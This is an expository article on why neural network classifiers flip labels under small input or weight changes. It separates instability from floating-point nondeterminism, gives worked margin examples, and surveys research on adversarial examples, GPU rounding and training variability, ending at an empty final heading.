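# Instability of Neural Network Classifiers under Small Changes to Inputs or Weights

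## What it means for a classifier to be unstable

A neural network classifier is a program that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes. It takes an image, a sound recording or a set of sensor readings and returns one label, such as "car" or "airplane". Its behavior depends on stored numbers called weights, which a training procedure adjusts until its labels match those in a set of examples. Even a small network for reading handwritten digits has more than 60,000 weights.

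A neural network classifier is unstable when a very small change to its input or weights changes the label it assigns. Huang, Kwiatkowska and colleagues (2016) used the word for changes to the input in *Safety Verification of Deep Neural Networks*. They showed four photographs of automobiles that a highly trained network labeled correctly. After slight changes to the photographs, the network labeled them bird, frog, airplane and horse, although a person would still clearly see automobiles. They were worried about self-driving cars, where a wrong label may go directly to the software that steers and brakes.

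Instability differs from nondeterminism, in which the same input and weights can give different outputs on different runs. An unstable classifier may return the same label on every run, as long as nothing changes.

### From scores to a label

The network computes a score for each class (many papers call it a "logit") and picks the class with the highest score. *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free* (Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues, 2024) gives the standard notation, slightly simplified here. The input x is a list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel, and θ is the set of all the weights. The network is a function f that turns x and θ into a list of scores, and label(x, θ) is the class with the highest score.

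The network computes the scores in many small steps. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds a constant and passes the sum through a fixed function (Petersen and Zech, 2025, *Mathematical theory of deep learning*). With the functions in common use, each step is continuous, so a sufficiently small change in the input changes the scores only slightly.

Most classifiers also use the softmax function to turn their scores into numbers that look like probabilities. Softmax raises e to the power of each score, then divides each result by the sum of all the results. *Introduction to Neural Network Verification* (Albarghouthi, 2021) shows that the outputs lie between 0 and 1 and sum to 1. A higher score always gives a higher output, so softmax never changes which class ranks first.

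The margin is the gap between the highest and second-highest scores. The decision boundary is the set of inputs at which the top two scores tie, and crossing it changes the label.

A toy classifier with two inputs and four weights illustrates how a smooth change in the scores can change the label abruptly. The score for "car" is 1.5·x₁ + 0.6·x₂, and the score for "airplane" is 0.4·x₁ + 1.6·x₂. When both inputs equal 1, the scores are 2.1 for "car" and 2.0 for "airplane", a margin of 0.1.

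| Change | "Car" score | "Airplane" score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.100 | 2.000 | car |
| Inputs become 0.95 and 1.05 | 2.055 | 2.060 | airplane |
| Inputs become 1.05 and 1.05 | 2.205 | 2.100 | car |
| Both "car" weights fall by 0.03, both "airplane" weights rise by 0.03 | 2.040 | 2.060 | airplane |

In the second row no score moves by more than 3 percent. The softmax value for "car" falls only from 52.5 percent to 49.9 percent. But the label has no intermediate state between "car" and "airplane", so software that reads only the label gets a completely different answer. *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* (Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues, 2020) describes a classifier as the rounding of a continuous function, and this rounding causes the jump in the label.

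In the third row, each input changes by 0.05, the same amount as in the second row, but the label stays the same. The effect of a perturbation therefore depends on its direction as well as its size. This is why a worst-case perturbation found by search can flip a label that random perturbations of the same size almost never change.

### The size of a change

Researchers commonly measure the size of a change to an image in two ways, using δ for the list of changes to its pixels. The first measure, ‖δ‖∞, is the largest change to any single pixel, regardless of how many pixels change. The second, ‖δ‖₂, is the Euclidean length of δ, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes.

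The largest change to any pixel and the Euclidean distance can give very different sizes for the same change. Albarghouthi illustrates this with a handwritten 7 from MNIST, a standard collection of digit images with 784 pixels each, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Adding a one-pixel white dot to the black background is a change of size 1 by both measures. A faint change of 0.2 to every pixel has size 0.2 by the first measure and 5.6 by the second. A limit on the largest pixel change therefore works well for faint noise across the whole image but poorly for dots, because a limit of 1, which is needed to allow the dot, also allows an image that is entirely black. For color photographs, a common limit is 8/255 per pixel, or eight steps on the 256-step scale computers use to store brightness.

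### Instability in symbols

Fix a limit ε on the size of the change. A classifier is unstable to its input at x if there is some δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for which

label(x + δ, θ) ≠ label(x, θ).

It is unstable to its weights at x if there is some η, a list of changes to the weights, with ‖η‖ ≤ ε for which

label(x, θ + η) ≠ label(x, θ).

The input definition is the negation of the standard one in this literature. Ngnawé and colleagues call a network ε-robust at x when no such δ exists. The weight definition exchanges the roles of x and θ. The two differ in practice because an altered input affects one decision, while an altered weight stays in place for every input that follows.

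Instability can also be measured by the size of the smallest change that alters the label, without fixing ε. Wang, Jha and Chaudhuri (2017), in *Analyzing the Robustness of Nearest Neighbors to Adversarial Examples*, define the robustness radius at x as the shortest distance from x to an input with a different label. (Adversarial examples are inputs that someone has altered slightly to change the label.) In the toy classifier, the margin equals 1.1·x₁ − 1.0·x₂. Dividing the margin of 0.1 by 1.1 + 1.0 gives a radius of about 0.048 when distance is the largest change to either coordinate. Dividing it by √(1.1² + 1.0²) gives a radius of about 0.067 in Euclidean distance. Shifting all four weights by 0.025 in the worst directions produces a tie, and any larger shift in those directions flips the label.

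The margin is therefore a gap between scores, while the radius is a distance between inputs, although some authors call both margins. They are related by how steeply the scores change. Suppose that no score can change by more than L per unit of perturbation. A perturbation of size ε can then lower the top score by at most Lε and raise the runner-up by at most Lε, so a label with margin m is safe as long as ε stays below m/(2L). Yang and colleagues prove a version of this bound, which is conservative. In the toy case, L is 2.1 when perturbations are measured by their largest change, and the formula guarantees safety only up to 0.024, half the true radius.

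Nobody has a practical way to compute the exact radius for a deep network, but the margin is easy to compute from the scores the network already produces. Ngnawé and colleagues used search to estimate the radius in networks trained to resist perturbations. In most of these networks, inputs with small margins also tended to have small radii. This relationship didn't hold in two of the networks, so a wide margin is evidence of stability but doesn't prove it.

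The international standard ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Artificial intelligence (AI) — Assessment of the robustness of neural networks* (2023), defines stability as the extent to which a network's output "remains the same when its inputs are changed". The definition in a 2025 draft of a companion part, which has the same title, instead refers to "invariant output under specified perturbations on input", so an assessor has to specify the perturbations first. Neither definition mentions changes to weights.

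In physics, "parametric instability" refers to an oscillation that grows because some property of the system, such as the length of a pendulum, varies periodically. This does not happen in a classifier, so the term could be misleading as a name for instability under small changes to the weights, even though the weights are a network's parameters.

### Stability is worth having only with accuracy

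A classifier that returns "car" for every input is perfectly stable but useless. Wang and colleagues point out that only such a constant classifier can meet a minimum robustness radius at every possible input. Any classifier that uses more than one label has a boundary somewhere, and inputs right beside the boundary have a radius close to zero. They therefore measure stability only at inputs that resemble real data. Their measure, astuteness, is the fraction of these examples on which the label is correct and the radius is at least some chosen r.

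How astute a classifier can be depends on how much room the data leave for the boundary. Yang and colleagues measured this in four image collections. In MNIST, any two training images with different labels differ by at least 0.737 at some pixel, while experimenters typically test perturbations of 0.1. For CIFAR-10, a collection of small color photographs, the figures are 0.212 and 0.031. The smallest separation was in a collection of house numbers, where the figures were 0.094 and 0.031 after three duplicate or very noisy images were removed. In these collections, then, a boundary could separate the classes and still be farther from every example than the size of a typical test perturbation.

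That room is smaller than it looks, because some small changes should change the label. One short stroke turns a 3 into an 8. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) turned a 3 into a 5 by altering 20 pixels. They also edited MNIST digits by hand, changing no pixel by more than 0.3, and showed the results to volunteers. For 26 percent of these images, at least 70 percent of the volunteers agreed on a digit other than the original. Given the figure of 0.737, a classifier could hold its label within 0.36 of every training image without contradicting the MNIST training set, but it would still be wrong about digits that people can read.

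A flipped label is a fault only when the change that caused it should not have mattered. Huang and colleagues therefore test stability within a region around the input where a person would give every image the same label. That region is hard to define exactly, because two changes to a goldfinch photograph can have the same Euclidean length even though one adds faint noise and the other replaces the bird with a pineapple. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a measure of distance that always respects human labels is as hard as constructing a perfect classifier. In practice, researchers choose a small limit on the size of the change, ε, and assume that no change within it alters what the image shows. This assumption is usually reasonable when ε is 8/255 per pixel, but not when it is 0.3 or 0.4.

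### Error, shift and miscalibration

A classifier is unstable when two nearly identical computations give different labels. A classifier can therefore be stable and still wrong. Tramèr and colleagues showed this with an MNIST network that had a certificate, meaning a proof that no perturbation up to a stated size changes the label. For 87 percent of the test images, the network's label was correct and was proven not to change under perturbations of up to 0.4 per pixel. The researchers then edited 50 digits by hand within that limit, turning them into other digits. The proof remained valid and the network's labels rarely changed, so the network agreed with people on 12 percent of the edited images.

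Instability concerns two inputs that lie close together, whereas distribution shift means that the inputs in use come from a different population than the training inputs. ISO/IEC's draft gives the example of a speech recognizer built for the German of Germany that is used on Austrian German. It also describes a system designed for equal numbers of male and female speakers but used by speakers who are 80 percent men. That system's performance may change even though nobody has altered any recording.

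Sources differ on how to classify a photograph of a panda with almost invisible noise added. Petersen and Zech place it outside the data distribution because it is a corrupted copy and no longer a photograph, though a person still sees a panda. ISO/IEC's draft places such inputs under robustness inside the intended domain. Both positions are defensible, and the definition of instability does not depend on which is right. It requires only that the noisy copy lie within ε of the original and get a different label.

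A classifier is well calibrated if its reported probabilities match how often its labels are correct. For example, about 80 percent of the inputs it labels "car" with 80 percent probability should be cars. The toy classifier's 52.5 percent for "car" could be perfectly calibrated even though a change of 0.05 would flip the label.

Multiplying all four toy weights by 100 changes the scores to 210 and 200, and the softmax probability of "car" becomes 99.995 percent. The decision boundary does not move, because both scores grow by the same factor, so the same nudge of 0.05 still gives "airplane". The network is much more confident but no more stable to changes in its input. This is a problem for a suggestion in ISO/IEC's draft to treat low entropy (probability concentrated on few classes) as a sign of robustness. Comparing entropy between two networks can be meaningless if their scores are on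 different scales. Comparing it within a single network is more useful, for the same reason that comparing margins is.

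## Why instability is not nondeterminism

Suppose the toy classifier from the previous section runs on hardware that always gives the same result, down to the last bit, for the same input. Its two inputs are the grey levels of a camera with two pixels, each between 0 and 255. When the pixels read 101 and 111, the scores are 218.1 for "car" and 218.0 for "airplane", so the label is "car". When the second pixel reads 112 instead, the scores are 218.7 and 219.6, and the label is "airplane". If an engineer replays these two frames a million times, the classifier will label the first "car" and the second "airplane" every time. The system is deterministic but unstable, because a change of one grey level flips the label.

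*Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks* (Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme, 2023) defines two properties of inference, which means running a trained network on an input. Inference is deterministic if the same input and network always produce the same output on the same platform, and consistent if they produce the same output on every platform. Both definitions keep the input and network fixed, whereas instability involves a small change to one of them, so a classifier can be unstable without being nondeterministic or inconsistent, and vice versa.

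| | Stable at this input | Unstable at this input |
|---|---|---|
| **Deterministic** | The toy classifier at grey levels 200 and 50. The label is always "car", and a few grey levels make no difference. | The toy classifier at 101 and 111. The label is always "car", but at 101 and 112 it is always "airplane". |
| **Nondeterministic** | A large network whose scores vary in their last digits from run to run, given a clear photograph of a car. The label is "car" on every run. | The same network, given a photograph for which the top two scores almost tie. The label can differ between runs, and a faint change to the photograph can also flip it. |

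### Where nondeterminism comes from

A trained network involves no randomness. Its outputs can still vary between runs because computers round numbers, and the rounded result of a long sum depends on the order of the additions.

Schlögl and colleagues illustrate this with a computer that keeps only one significant digit. It can store every whole number up to 10 exactly, but it must round 11 to 10. Suppose it computes 7 + 4 − 5. If it starts with 7 + 4, it gets 11, rounds to 10, subtracts 5 and returns 5. If it starts with 4 − 5, it gets −1, adds 7 and returns 6, which is correct.

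Real hardware keeps more digits, about seven in the common 32-bit format, but it has the same problem. In *Hardware-Triggered Backdoors* (2026), Möller, Imgrund and colleagues summed the squares of 10,000 copies of 0.01 on two Nvidia GPUs (the graphics processors that run most large networks). The exact answer is 1. An A100 returned 0.99999994 and an H100 returned 0.99999905, because the two chips group the additions differently.

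Adding the same numbers in the same order always produces the same rounding errors, so rounding alone doesn't make a computer nondeterministic. Results can vary when the order depends on timing, for example when many processor threads each add their share to a running total as soon as they finish. In *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications*, Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2024) computed one such sum ten times on an ordinary processor and got five different answers, which agreed in their first 15 digits. When they forced the threads to add in a fixed order, all ten answers were identical.

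On GPUs, the choice of algorithm is another source of variation. Many image networks consist largely of convolutions, operations that slide a small grid of weights across the image. A convolution can be computed in several ways that are mathematically equivalent but round at different points. Just before the first inference, the software that Schlögl and colleagues studied times each available method once on random data and picks the fastest for each layer of the network. Other activity on the machine can change which method is fastest. On one Nvidia P100, 33 runs of the same network on the same data used six different sequences of algorithms and produced four different outputs.

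### How much the outputs vary

Schlögl and colleagues ran image classifiers on 75 platforms, some in their own laboratory and the rest rented from Google and Amazon. They used TensorFlow 2.5.0 throughout and compared the softmax outputs bit by bit. For the same network and input, the platforms produced up to 26 different sets of softmax values.

None of the 64 platforms that used only ordinary processors (CPUs) was nondeterministic, but together they produced between 3 and 16 different outputs, depending on the network. The outputs differed mostly because processors vary in how many numbers they can handle at once and in how they divide work among their cores. On the 11 platforms with GPUs, 39 of 99 outputs were nondeterministic. Label flips were rare on natural images, so the variation did not show up in the usual measures of accuracy.

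Parallel execution makes nondeterminism possible, but a programmer can prevent it by fixing the order of the work. The CPUs in this experiment worked in parallel and repeated their outputs exactly. The GPUs did too when Schlögl and colleagues held constant the choice of algorithm and the other causes of nondeterminism they had found. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) is therefore wrong to state that parallel execution "always introduces non-determinism in the results", whether on GPUs or on CPUs with several cores.

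In *Same Text, Different Prediction*, Kasa, Kasa and Negi (2026) ran a similar study on text classifiers. They trained 180 and analyzed the 158 that did clearly better than guessing. Repeating a run under identical conditions reproduced the scores to the last bit in every configuration they tried. They then changed one condition at a time. Changing only the batch size, the number of texts processed together, flipped no labels in 32-bit arithmetic. In a coarser 16-bit format, the same change moved up to 56.7 percentage points of probability between classes, and the labels that flipped mostly had small margins.

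Their largest effect came from padding. Software that processes texts in batches pads the shorter ones with blanks, and in the classifiers built on GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the blanks went on the left. These networks also counted each word's position from the left edge. Padding a text to a different length therefore changed every word's position number, which flipped the label in about one in five comparisons, including many where the margin was not small. Numbering the words from the first real word removed the effect. The network had received a different input each time and would have repeated each label exactly if given the same input again, but a customer who saw the same review labeled positive in one batch and negative in another would probably call the system random.

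### How instability turns rounding into label flips

Let ρ be the most that rounding can move any score. Two runs on the same input can give different labels only if the margin is no larger than about 2ρ. The bound in the previous section has the same form, but replaces ρ with Lε, the most that a perturbation can move any score. Rounding and input noise can both flip labels near the decision boundary, but they differ in how far from the boundary an input can be and still have its label flipped.

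In the two-pixel camera, changing the second pixel by one grey level moves the margin by 1.0, while rounding in 32-bit arithmetic moves it by less than 0.0001. The one-level change can therefore flip the label over a range of margins at least 10,000 times as wide as rounding can. This is why rounding rarely flips the label of a natural image, while small pixel changes found by search often do.

Shanmugavelu, Taillefumier and colleagues (2025) measured the narrower band directly in *Robustness of deep learning classification to adversarial input on GPUs*. They placed points exactly on the boundary of a linear classifier with 1,000 inputs, then moved them away in steps of a trillionth. In 1,000 runs on a GPU, the label stopped varying after 700 steps. When they simulated every possible order of addition, it stopped varying after 2,400 steps. Repeated runs therefore miss some possible flips,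 but beyond 2,400 steps (2.4 billionths) no order of addition can change the label. These figures are for 64-bit arithmetic, and the band is wider at lower precision.

Deep networks can also amplify a rounding difference as it passes from layer to layer. A difference that arises in the first layer is a small perturbation of the later layers' input. If those layers are steep, they amplify it as they would amplify noise in the image. Schlögl and colleagues found that rounding differences can also disappear. In one network, two versions of the intermediate results became identical again after a later convolution.

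Spiking networks can strongly amplify small differences because their units send a pulse only when the accumulated input crosses a threshold, so a tiny difference can decide whether a pulse occurs. *Learning Without Clocks* (2026) describes running one such network on two types of GPU with identical inputs and deterministic settings. The predictions differed between the GPUs at some point during 11 of 99 sound clips. The researchers infer that the thresholds caused this because they had ruled out other differences, but they did not trace individual pulses.

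A search can find inputs that lie between a network's decision boundaries on two platforms. Möller, Pirch and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Inputs for Linear Algebra Backends*, constructed ordinary 8-bit images that a single network labeled in three different ways, depending on which mathematics library did the multiplication. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment*, looked for changes of at most 0.03 per pixel that would leave a medical image correctly labeled on one GPU but not on several. They found such changes for 21 to 27 percent of images with ResNet-18, a widely used image network. These rates measure how often a search succeeds, so they are only weak evidence of how often two hospitals with different hardware would get different labels for an unaltered scan.

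### Is an unstable network random in practice?

The distinction between instability and nondeterminism may seem academic to someone who operates a perception system. No camera delivers exactly the same frame twice, because sensor noise shifts many pixels by a grey level or more. If the scene lies near a decision boundary, the label changes unpredictably from frame to frame, so for the operator the unstable network is effectively random.

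The labels look random to the operator, but the randomness is in the camera, not the network, so calling the network random is a poor guide to repair. An operator can test for nondeterminism by recording a frame whose label looked wrong and running it many times on the same machine. If the label varies, the execution is nondeterministic. If the label is the same every time but changes when a little noise is added to the recording, the network is unstable. Both can happen at once, and the test will show that too.

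Making execution deterministic makes results repeatable, which helps with finding bugs and reconstructing accidents. But every small change to the input or weights that would flip the classification still flips it. In their 2025 experiments, Shanmugavelu and colleagues trained 100 networks to sort research papers by topic, using the citations between the papers, and ran each network with and without a fixed order of addition.

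| Condition | Correct out of 500, order not fixed | Correct out of 500, order fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered inputs | 405 | 405 |
| Inputs altered by a strong search for errors | 301 | 301 |

Altering the inputs made the networks lose 104 correct answers, and fixing the order of addition recovered none of them. When the researchers also searched for the most harmful order of addition, the number correct fell to 287. Rounding could therefore add to the damage, although most of it came from the inputs. The researchers reasonably warn that tests that ignore rounding can overstate robustness.

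If every input that matters had a margin well above 2ρ, no label would change between runs, even on a nondeterministic machine. Stability therefore prevents most of the label changes that nondeterminism would cause, but making the machine deterministic does not make the classifier more stable. Even when the winning class stays the same, software that compares a score with a threshold or ranks items by score can still behave differently from run to run.

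Enforcing determinism can make a network slower, and it doesn't guarantee that different machines agree. TensorFlow has a setting that makes it choose the first available convolution algorithm instead of the fastest one. Schlögl and colleagues point out that different GPUs support different algorithms, so two machines with this setting can each give the same result on every run and still disagree with each other. Wang, Zhang and colleagues reduced the differences between some platforms by running a few sensitive layers at higher precision. With ResNet-18, their search then found no disagreements between one GPU and two. For one larger model, on one software platform, the search still found disagreements 86 percent of the time. Eliminating every disagreement between platforms would still not move the decision boundary away from the image.

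### Training is a separate matter

Training has its own sources of randomness, including the starting values of the weights and the order of the examples. Two training runs on the same data therefore normally produce different networks, but each network may be deterministic once its weights are fixed.

In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) compared the sources of randomness in training. They trained a 14-layer network on the CIFAR-10 photographs 100 times for each source, holding the others constant. The networks disagreed about equally often whichever source varied. Two networks that differed only in their starting weights disagreed on 10.7 percent of the test images on average, and two that differed only in the GPU's rounding behavior disagreed on 10.5 percent. When every source varied, the figure was again 10.7 percent.

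In one experiment, researchers removed all randomness from training and changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount a 32-bit number allows, such as from −0.0066514308 to −0.0066514313. After three passes through the training data, one network was 41 percent accurate and the other 31 percent. By the end of training, both had reached about 90 percent. Over 100 such runs, pairs of networks disagreed on 10.6 percent of the test images, almost as much as when every source of randomness was active.

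This is also instability, but of the training procedure. The small change comes before training starts, and hundreds of passes through the data can magnify it. Changing the last bit of one weight in a finished network is a different experiment, because no later training can magnify the effect. Summers and Dinneen also found that the same one-bit change before training altered no test predictions in a linear model, but that adding one hidden layer was enough to produce the effect.

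Accuracy hardly varied between runs, with a standard deviation of about a quarter of a percentage point, even though a tenth of the individual labels changed. The individual labels matter most to the people being classified. *Diagnostics for Individual-Level Prediction Instability in Machine Learning for Healthcare* (Miller and Blume, 2026) studied the instability of individual predictions using simulated data and records of heart attack patients, where the task was to predict death within 30 days. Miller and Blume retrained each type of model 100 times and tracked the risk it predicted for each patient.

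One measure is the decision flip rate, the fraction of pairs of retrained models that disagree about whether a patient's risk is above a chosen threshold. If 10 of the 100 models put a patient above the threshold and 90 put the same patient below it, 900 of the 4,950 pairs disagree, and the rate is 18 percent. In the simulated data, the models trained on 5,000 examples had almost the same overall accuracy, 74.0 to 74.1 percent. But the neural networks varied much more than logistic regression, a simpler statistical model, in the risks they gave individuals. For the most flexible models, changing only the random seed could shift an individual's predicted risk about as much as drawing a new set of training data.

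A hospital could make training deterministic by fixing the seed and the order of every operation. It would then get the same network each time, but the choice of that network would be as arbitrary as before, and a different seed would have led to different decisions for some patients. Averaging the outputs of several networks helps more. Summers and Dinneen found that two averages of 20 networks each disagreed on 2.0 percent of images, compared with 10.7 percent without averaging. Each average takes 20 times as much computation to train as a single network. Averaging five snapshots from a single training run takes less computation and reduced disagreement to 6.1 percent.

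Test results apply only to the weights that were tested. A retrained network with the same accuracy may fail on different inputs, so evidence about whether the original network was stable at a given input does not apply to the retrained one.

### What "non-deterministic" means in certification

Writers on aviation safety often call neural networks non-deterministic, or contrast them with deterministic software. They do not all mean the same thing by this, and the remedy depends on which meaning they intend.

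*Thinking the Certification Process of Embedded ML-Based Aeronautical* calls the learning process nondeterministic. Engineers can deal with that by freezing the weights before certification and keeping a full record of the data, settings and software that produced them. The US aviation regulator, the FAA, similarly distinguishes "learned" systems, whose weights no longer change, from "learning" systems, which continue to adapt in service. Its first approvals will concentrate on learned systems, according to Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Flaherty writes in *AI certification* that the finished model is deterministic.

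As a mathematical function, a trained classifier always gives the same output for the same input. Whether the installed system does too depends on the hardware and software that run it. Shanmugavelu and colleagues (2024) warn that variation between runs can prevent certification. The remedy for this variation is to fix the order of addition and the choice of algorithm, and to test on the same platform that will be used in flight.

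A glossary from the aviation news outlet The Air Current notes that people sometimes use "deterministic" to mean conventional software, written as explicit rules, even though a frozen network on suitable hardware may also be deterministic. This sense of the word has little to do with repeatability. Someone who calls a network non-deterministic in this sense is objecting that nobody wrote its behavior down as requirements. Addressing that objection requires evidence about what the network learned and from which data, and bit-exact hardware would not provide it.

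None of these remedies makes a network stable, and some descriptions of machine learning blur the difference between repeatability and stability. Bezzecchi and colleagues, who work for helicopter and avionics manufacturers, call the outputs of machine learning "probabilistic" but rightly add that they are "neither random nor unpredictable" in the ordinary sense. They then write that "given similar inputs, the model will respond consistently". This is true of a frozen network on a deterministic platform when the inputs are identical, but for similar inputs it is an assumption that has to be tested, and the automobile photographs of Huang and colleagues are a counterexample. Bezzecchi and colleagues' list of the properties that the FAA wants applicants to address includes sensitivity, meaning the change in the output when the input changes slightly. An applicant who proved that a network is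 perfectly repeatable would still have no evidence about its sensitivity.

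## Chosen changes to the input and the geometry behind them

The altered automobile photographs of Huang and colleagues are adversarial examples, a term that Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) introduced in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. They had expected a network that recognizes objects well to tolerate changes too faint for a person to see. To test this, they took a correctly labeled image x and a wrong label, then searched for the shortest change δ that would make the network give x + δ the wrong label while keeping every pixel between 0 and 1. Finding the exact minimum is too hard, so they used a standard optimization routine to find a good approximation. The routine found a δ that worked for every image and every network they tried. AlexNet, a well-known photograph classifier of the time, labeled a series of altered photographs "ostrich" after changes averaging 0.0065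 per pixel, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels.

Random changes did much less damage than chosen ones. On MNIST digits, chosen changes with a typical size of 0.06 per pixel left no correct labels. Random noise with a typical size of 1 made the digits hardly readable, yet 51 percent of the labels were still correct.

Szegedy and colleagues suggested that adversarial examples might form tiny pockets, scattered among ordinary images as densely as the fractions among the real numbers. Every test image would then have a pocket near it, but a test set would almost never contain a point from one. They also calculated an upper limit on how much each layer of AlexNet can stretch the difference between two inputs. The product of the limits for the eight layers with weights is about 790,000. But they noted that real inputs may not come close to a large limit, so the calculation shows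 only that adversarial examples are possible.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a simpler explanation. Designers build networks mostly from linear or nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train, and in a linear function with many inputs, small changes to each input can add up to a large change in the output. When they changed an image of a digit step by step in one harmful direction, the scores changed nearly linearly and the wrong label persisted over a wide range, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that adversarial examples lie in tiny pockets.

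### How small changes add up

A linear classifier with two classes has a margin of the form

m = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b.

For example, the toy classifier's margin, m = 1.1·x₁ − 1.0·x₂, has two inputs and b = 0. The classifier outputs "car" when m is positive and "airplane" when m is negative.

Suppose that each input may change by at most ε. The most harmful choice for a "car" lowers an input by ε if its weight is positive and raises it by ε if its weight is negative. Every term then falls by ε times the absolute value of its weight, so the margin falls by

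ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|).

Now suppose that a coin toss decides whether each input rises or falls by ε. Each term moves by the same amount as before, but the rises and falls mostly cancel. The average shift is zero, and its standard deviation is

ε√(w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²),

which is ε times the Euclidean length of the list of weights.

For example, take 1,000 inputs, each equal to 0.5, with 530 weights of +0.1, 470 weights of −0.1 and b = 0. The positive terms add up to 26.5 and the negative terms to −23.5, which leaves a margin of 3. A chosen change of 0.04 per input lowers the margin by 0.04 × 1,000 × 0.1 = 4, so the margin becomes −1 and the label flips. Changes of the same size with random signs shift the margin with a standard deviation of 0.04 × 0.1 × √1,000, or about 0.13. A random shift would have to be almost 24 standard deviations to flip the label, which never happens in practice.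 The chosen shift is √1,000, or about 32, times the standard deviation of the random one.

This ratio grows with the number of inputs. The table shows how much each input has to change, with the weights fixed at ±0.1 and the margin at 3.

| Number of inputs | Chosen change per input that removes the margin | Random change per input with a standard deviation of 3 in the margin | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
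| 10 | 3 | 9.5 | 3.2 |
| 100 | 0.3 | 3 | 10 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.95 | 32 |
| 10,000 | 0.003 | 0.3 | 100 |

A classifier with many inputs is not necessarily unstable. If all 1,000 weights were +0.1, the margin would be 50, and removing it would require changing each input by 0.5, enough to set every input to zero. The classifier in the example is fragile because its large positive and negative terms nearly cancel, leaving a small margin. The arithmetic explains how small changes add up, but not why training would produce weights like these.

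The ratio in the table is exactly √n only because all the weights have the same size. If a few weights are much larger than the rest, choosing the signs helps less. If changes are measured by Euclidean length, the gain from choosing the direction doesn't depend on the weights. The shortest path to the boundary is parallel to the weight vector. A random direction in d dimensions typically has only about 1/√d of its length along that path, so random noise must be about √d times as long as the shortest path to reach the boundary.

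Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, proved that this holds for every linear classifier, up to a constant factor. They compared the average distance to the boundary with the greatest length that noise can have while flipping the label no more than, say, 1 percent of the time. For images of 2,500 pixels, where √d is 50, their formulas give a noise length between about 15 and 34 times the average distance.

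They also compared chosen changes with random noise on handwritten 4s and 5s, scaled so that every image had length 1. For a linear classifier, chosen changes flipped the label at an average length of 0.08, while random noise had to be 0.97 long, almost as long as the image. For a classifier with a curved boundary (a third-degree polynomial), the figures were 0.24 and 2.51. The curved classifier was more stable, but the ratio between the two lengths was similar.

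A deep network has no single list of weights that determines its margin, but its scores are roughly linear near a given image, so the gradient can take the place of the weights. The gradient lists how fast the network's error grows as each pixel changes. Goodfellow and colleagues computed it once and moved every pixel by ε in the direction of its sign. On MNIST, with ε = 0.25, this gave a deep network an error rate of 89.4 percent, although people can still read the altered digits. If the scores curved sharply near each image, this method should usually fail, so its success supports the linear explanation.

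### Why heavy noise rarely flips a label

Sutton, Zhou and colleagues studied networks that are accurate and tolerate heavy random noise but fail under tiny chosen changes, in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (2023). They trained a small network on each pair of CIFAR-10 classes, such as airplanes and cats. They changed each correctly labeled image along the gradient until the network's label flipped, and recorded the size of the change. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to 2, 5 or 10 times as large, and counted the image as sensitive to noise if any of them flipped the label. They also tested two existing networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes.

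| Test images | CIFAR-10 pairs (median) | ImageNet, ResNet50 | ImageNet, VGG19 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly labeled | 95.8% | 70.8% | 66.5% |
| Of these, flipped by a chosen change | 90.0% | 94.2% | 97.1% |
| Of those flipped, sensitive to noise 2 times as long | 0.17% | not measured | not measured |
| Of those flipped, sensitive to noise 5 times as long | 2.6% | not measured | not measured |
| Of those flipped, sensitive to noise 10 times as long | 40.6% | 2.5% | 1.4% |

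The 40.6 percent overstates the harm that noise does, because a picture counts even if only one of 2,000 perturbations flips its label. At ten times the length, 83 of the 2,000 perturbations flipped the label of one cat picture, and only 4 flipped the label of one airplane picture. Noise of this length moved some pixels in the cat picture by more than the whole range from black to white.

Sutton and colleagues explain these results with a theorem about an image at distance r from a flat boundary in n dimensions. If noise moves the image to a random point in a ball of radius R around it, the probability of crossing the boundary is at most

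½(1 − r²/R²)^(n/2).

A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs (32 × 32 pixels in three colors). For noise ten times as long as r, the formula gives a probability of at most about one in ten million.

The measured rates of 83 and 4 in 2,000 are far higher, so a flat boundary at the recorded distance cannot fully explain them. The search followed only one direction, so it could have overestimated the distance. For some pairs of classes, random noise no longer than the chosen change flipped a few images, so the search had missed a closer part of the boundary. Real boundaries are also curved. But the theory seems right that random flips are rarer when each image has more inputs. Noise ten times as long flipped a much smaller share of the ImageNet images, which have about 150,000 inputs each, although the ImageNet networks also differ from the small ones in other ways.

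Random noise of length R moves an image toward the boundary by only about R/√n. If most images lie at least a fixed distance from the boundary, the noise is too weak to push them across it once n is large. Sutton and colleagues also constructed two classes that meet at the boundary with no gap between them, and there random noise kept flipping labels at a roughly constant rate however large n became. A small gap can therefore make a classifier look stable in tests with random noise even though chosen changes can still flip its labels.

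For the same reason, random noise rarely undoes a chosen change. In the example with 1,000 inputs, the chosen change leaves a margin of −1. Random noise with a standard deviation of 0.13 almost never makes the margin positive again.

### Patterns that people do not see

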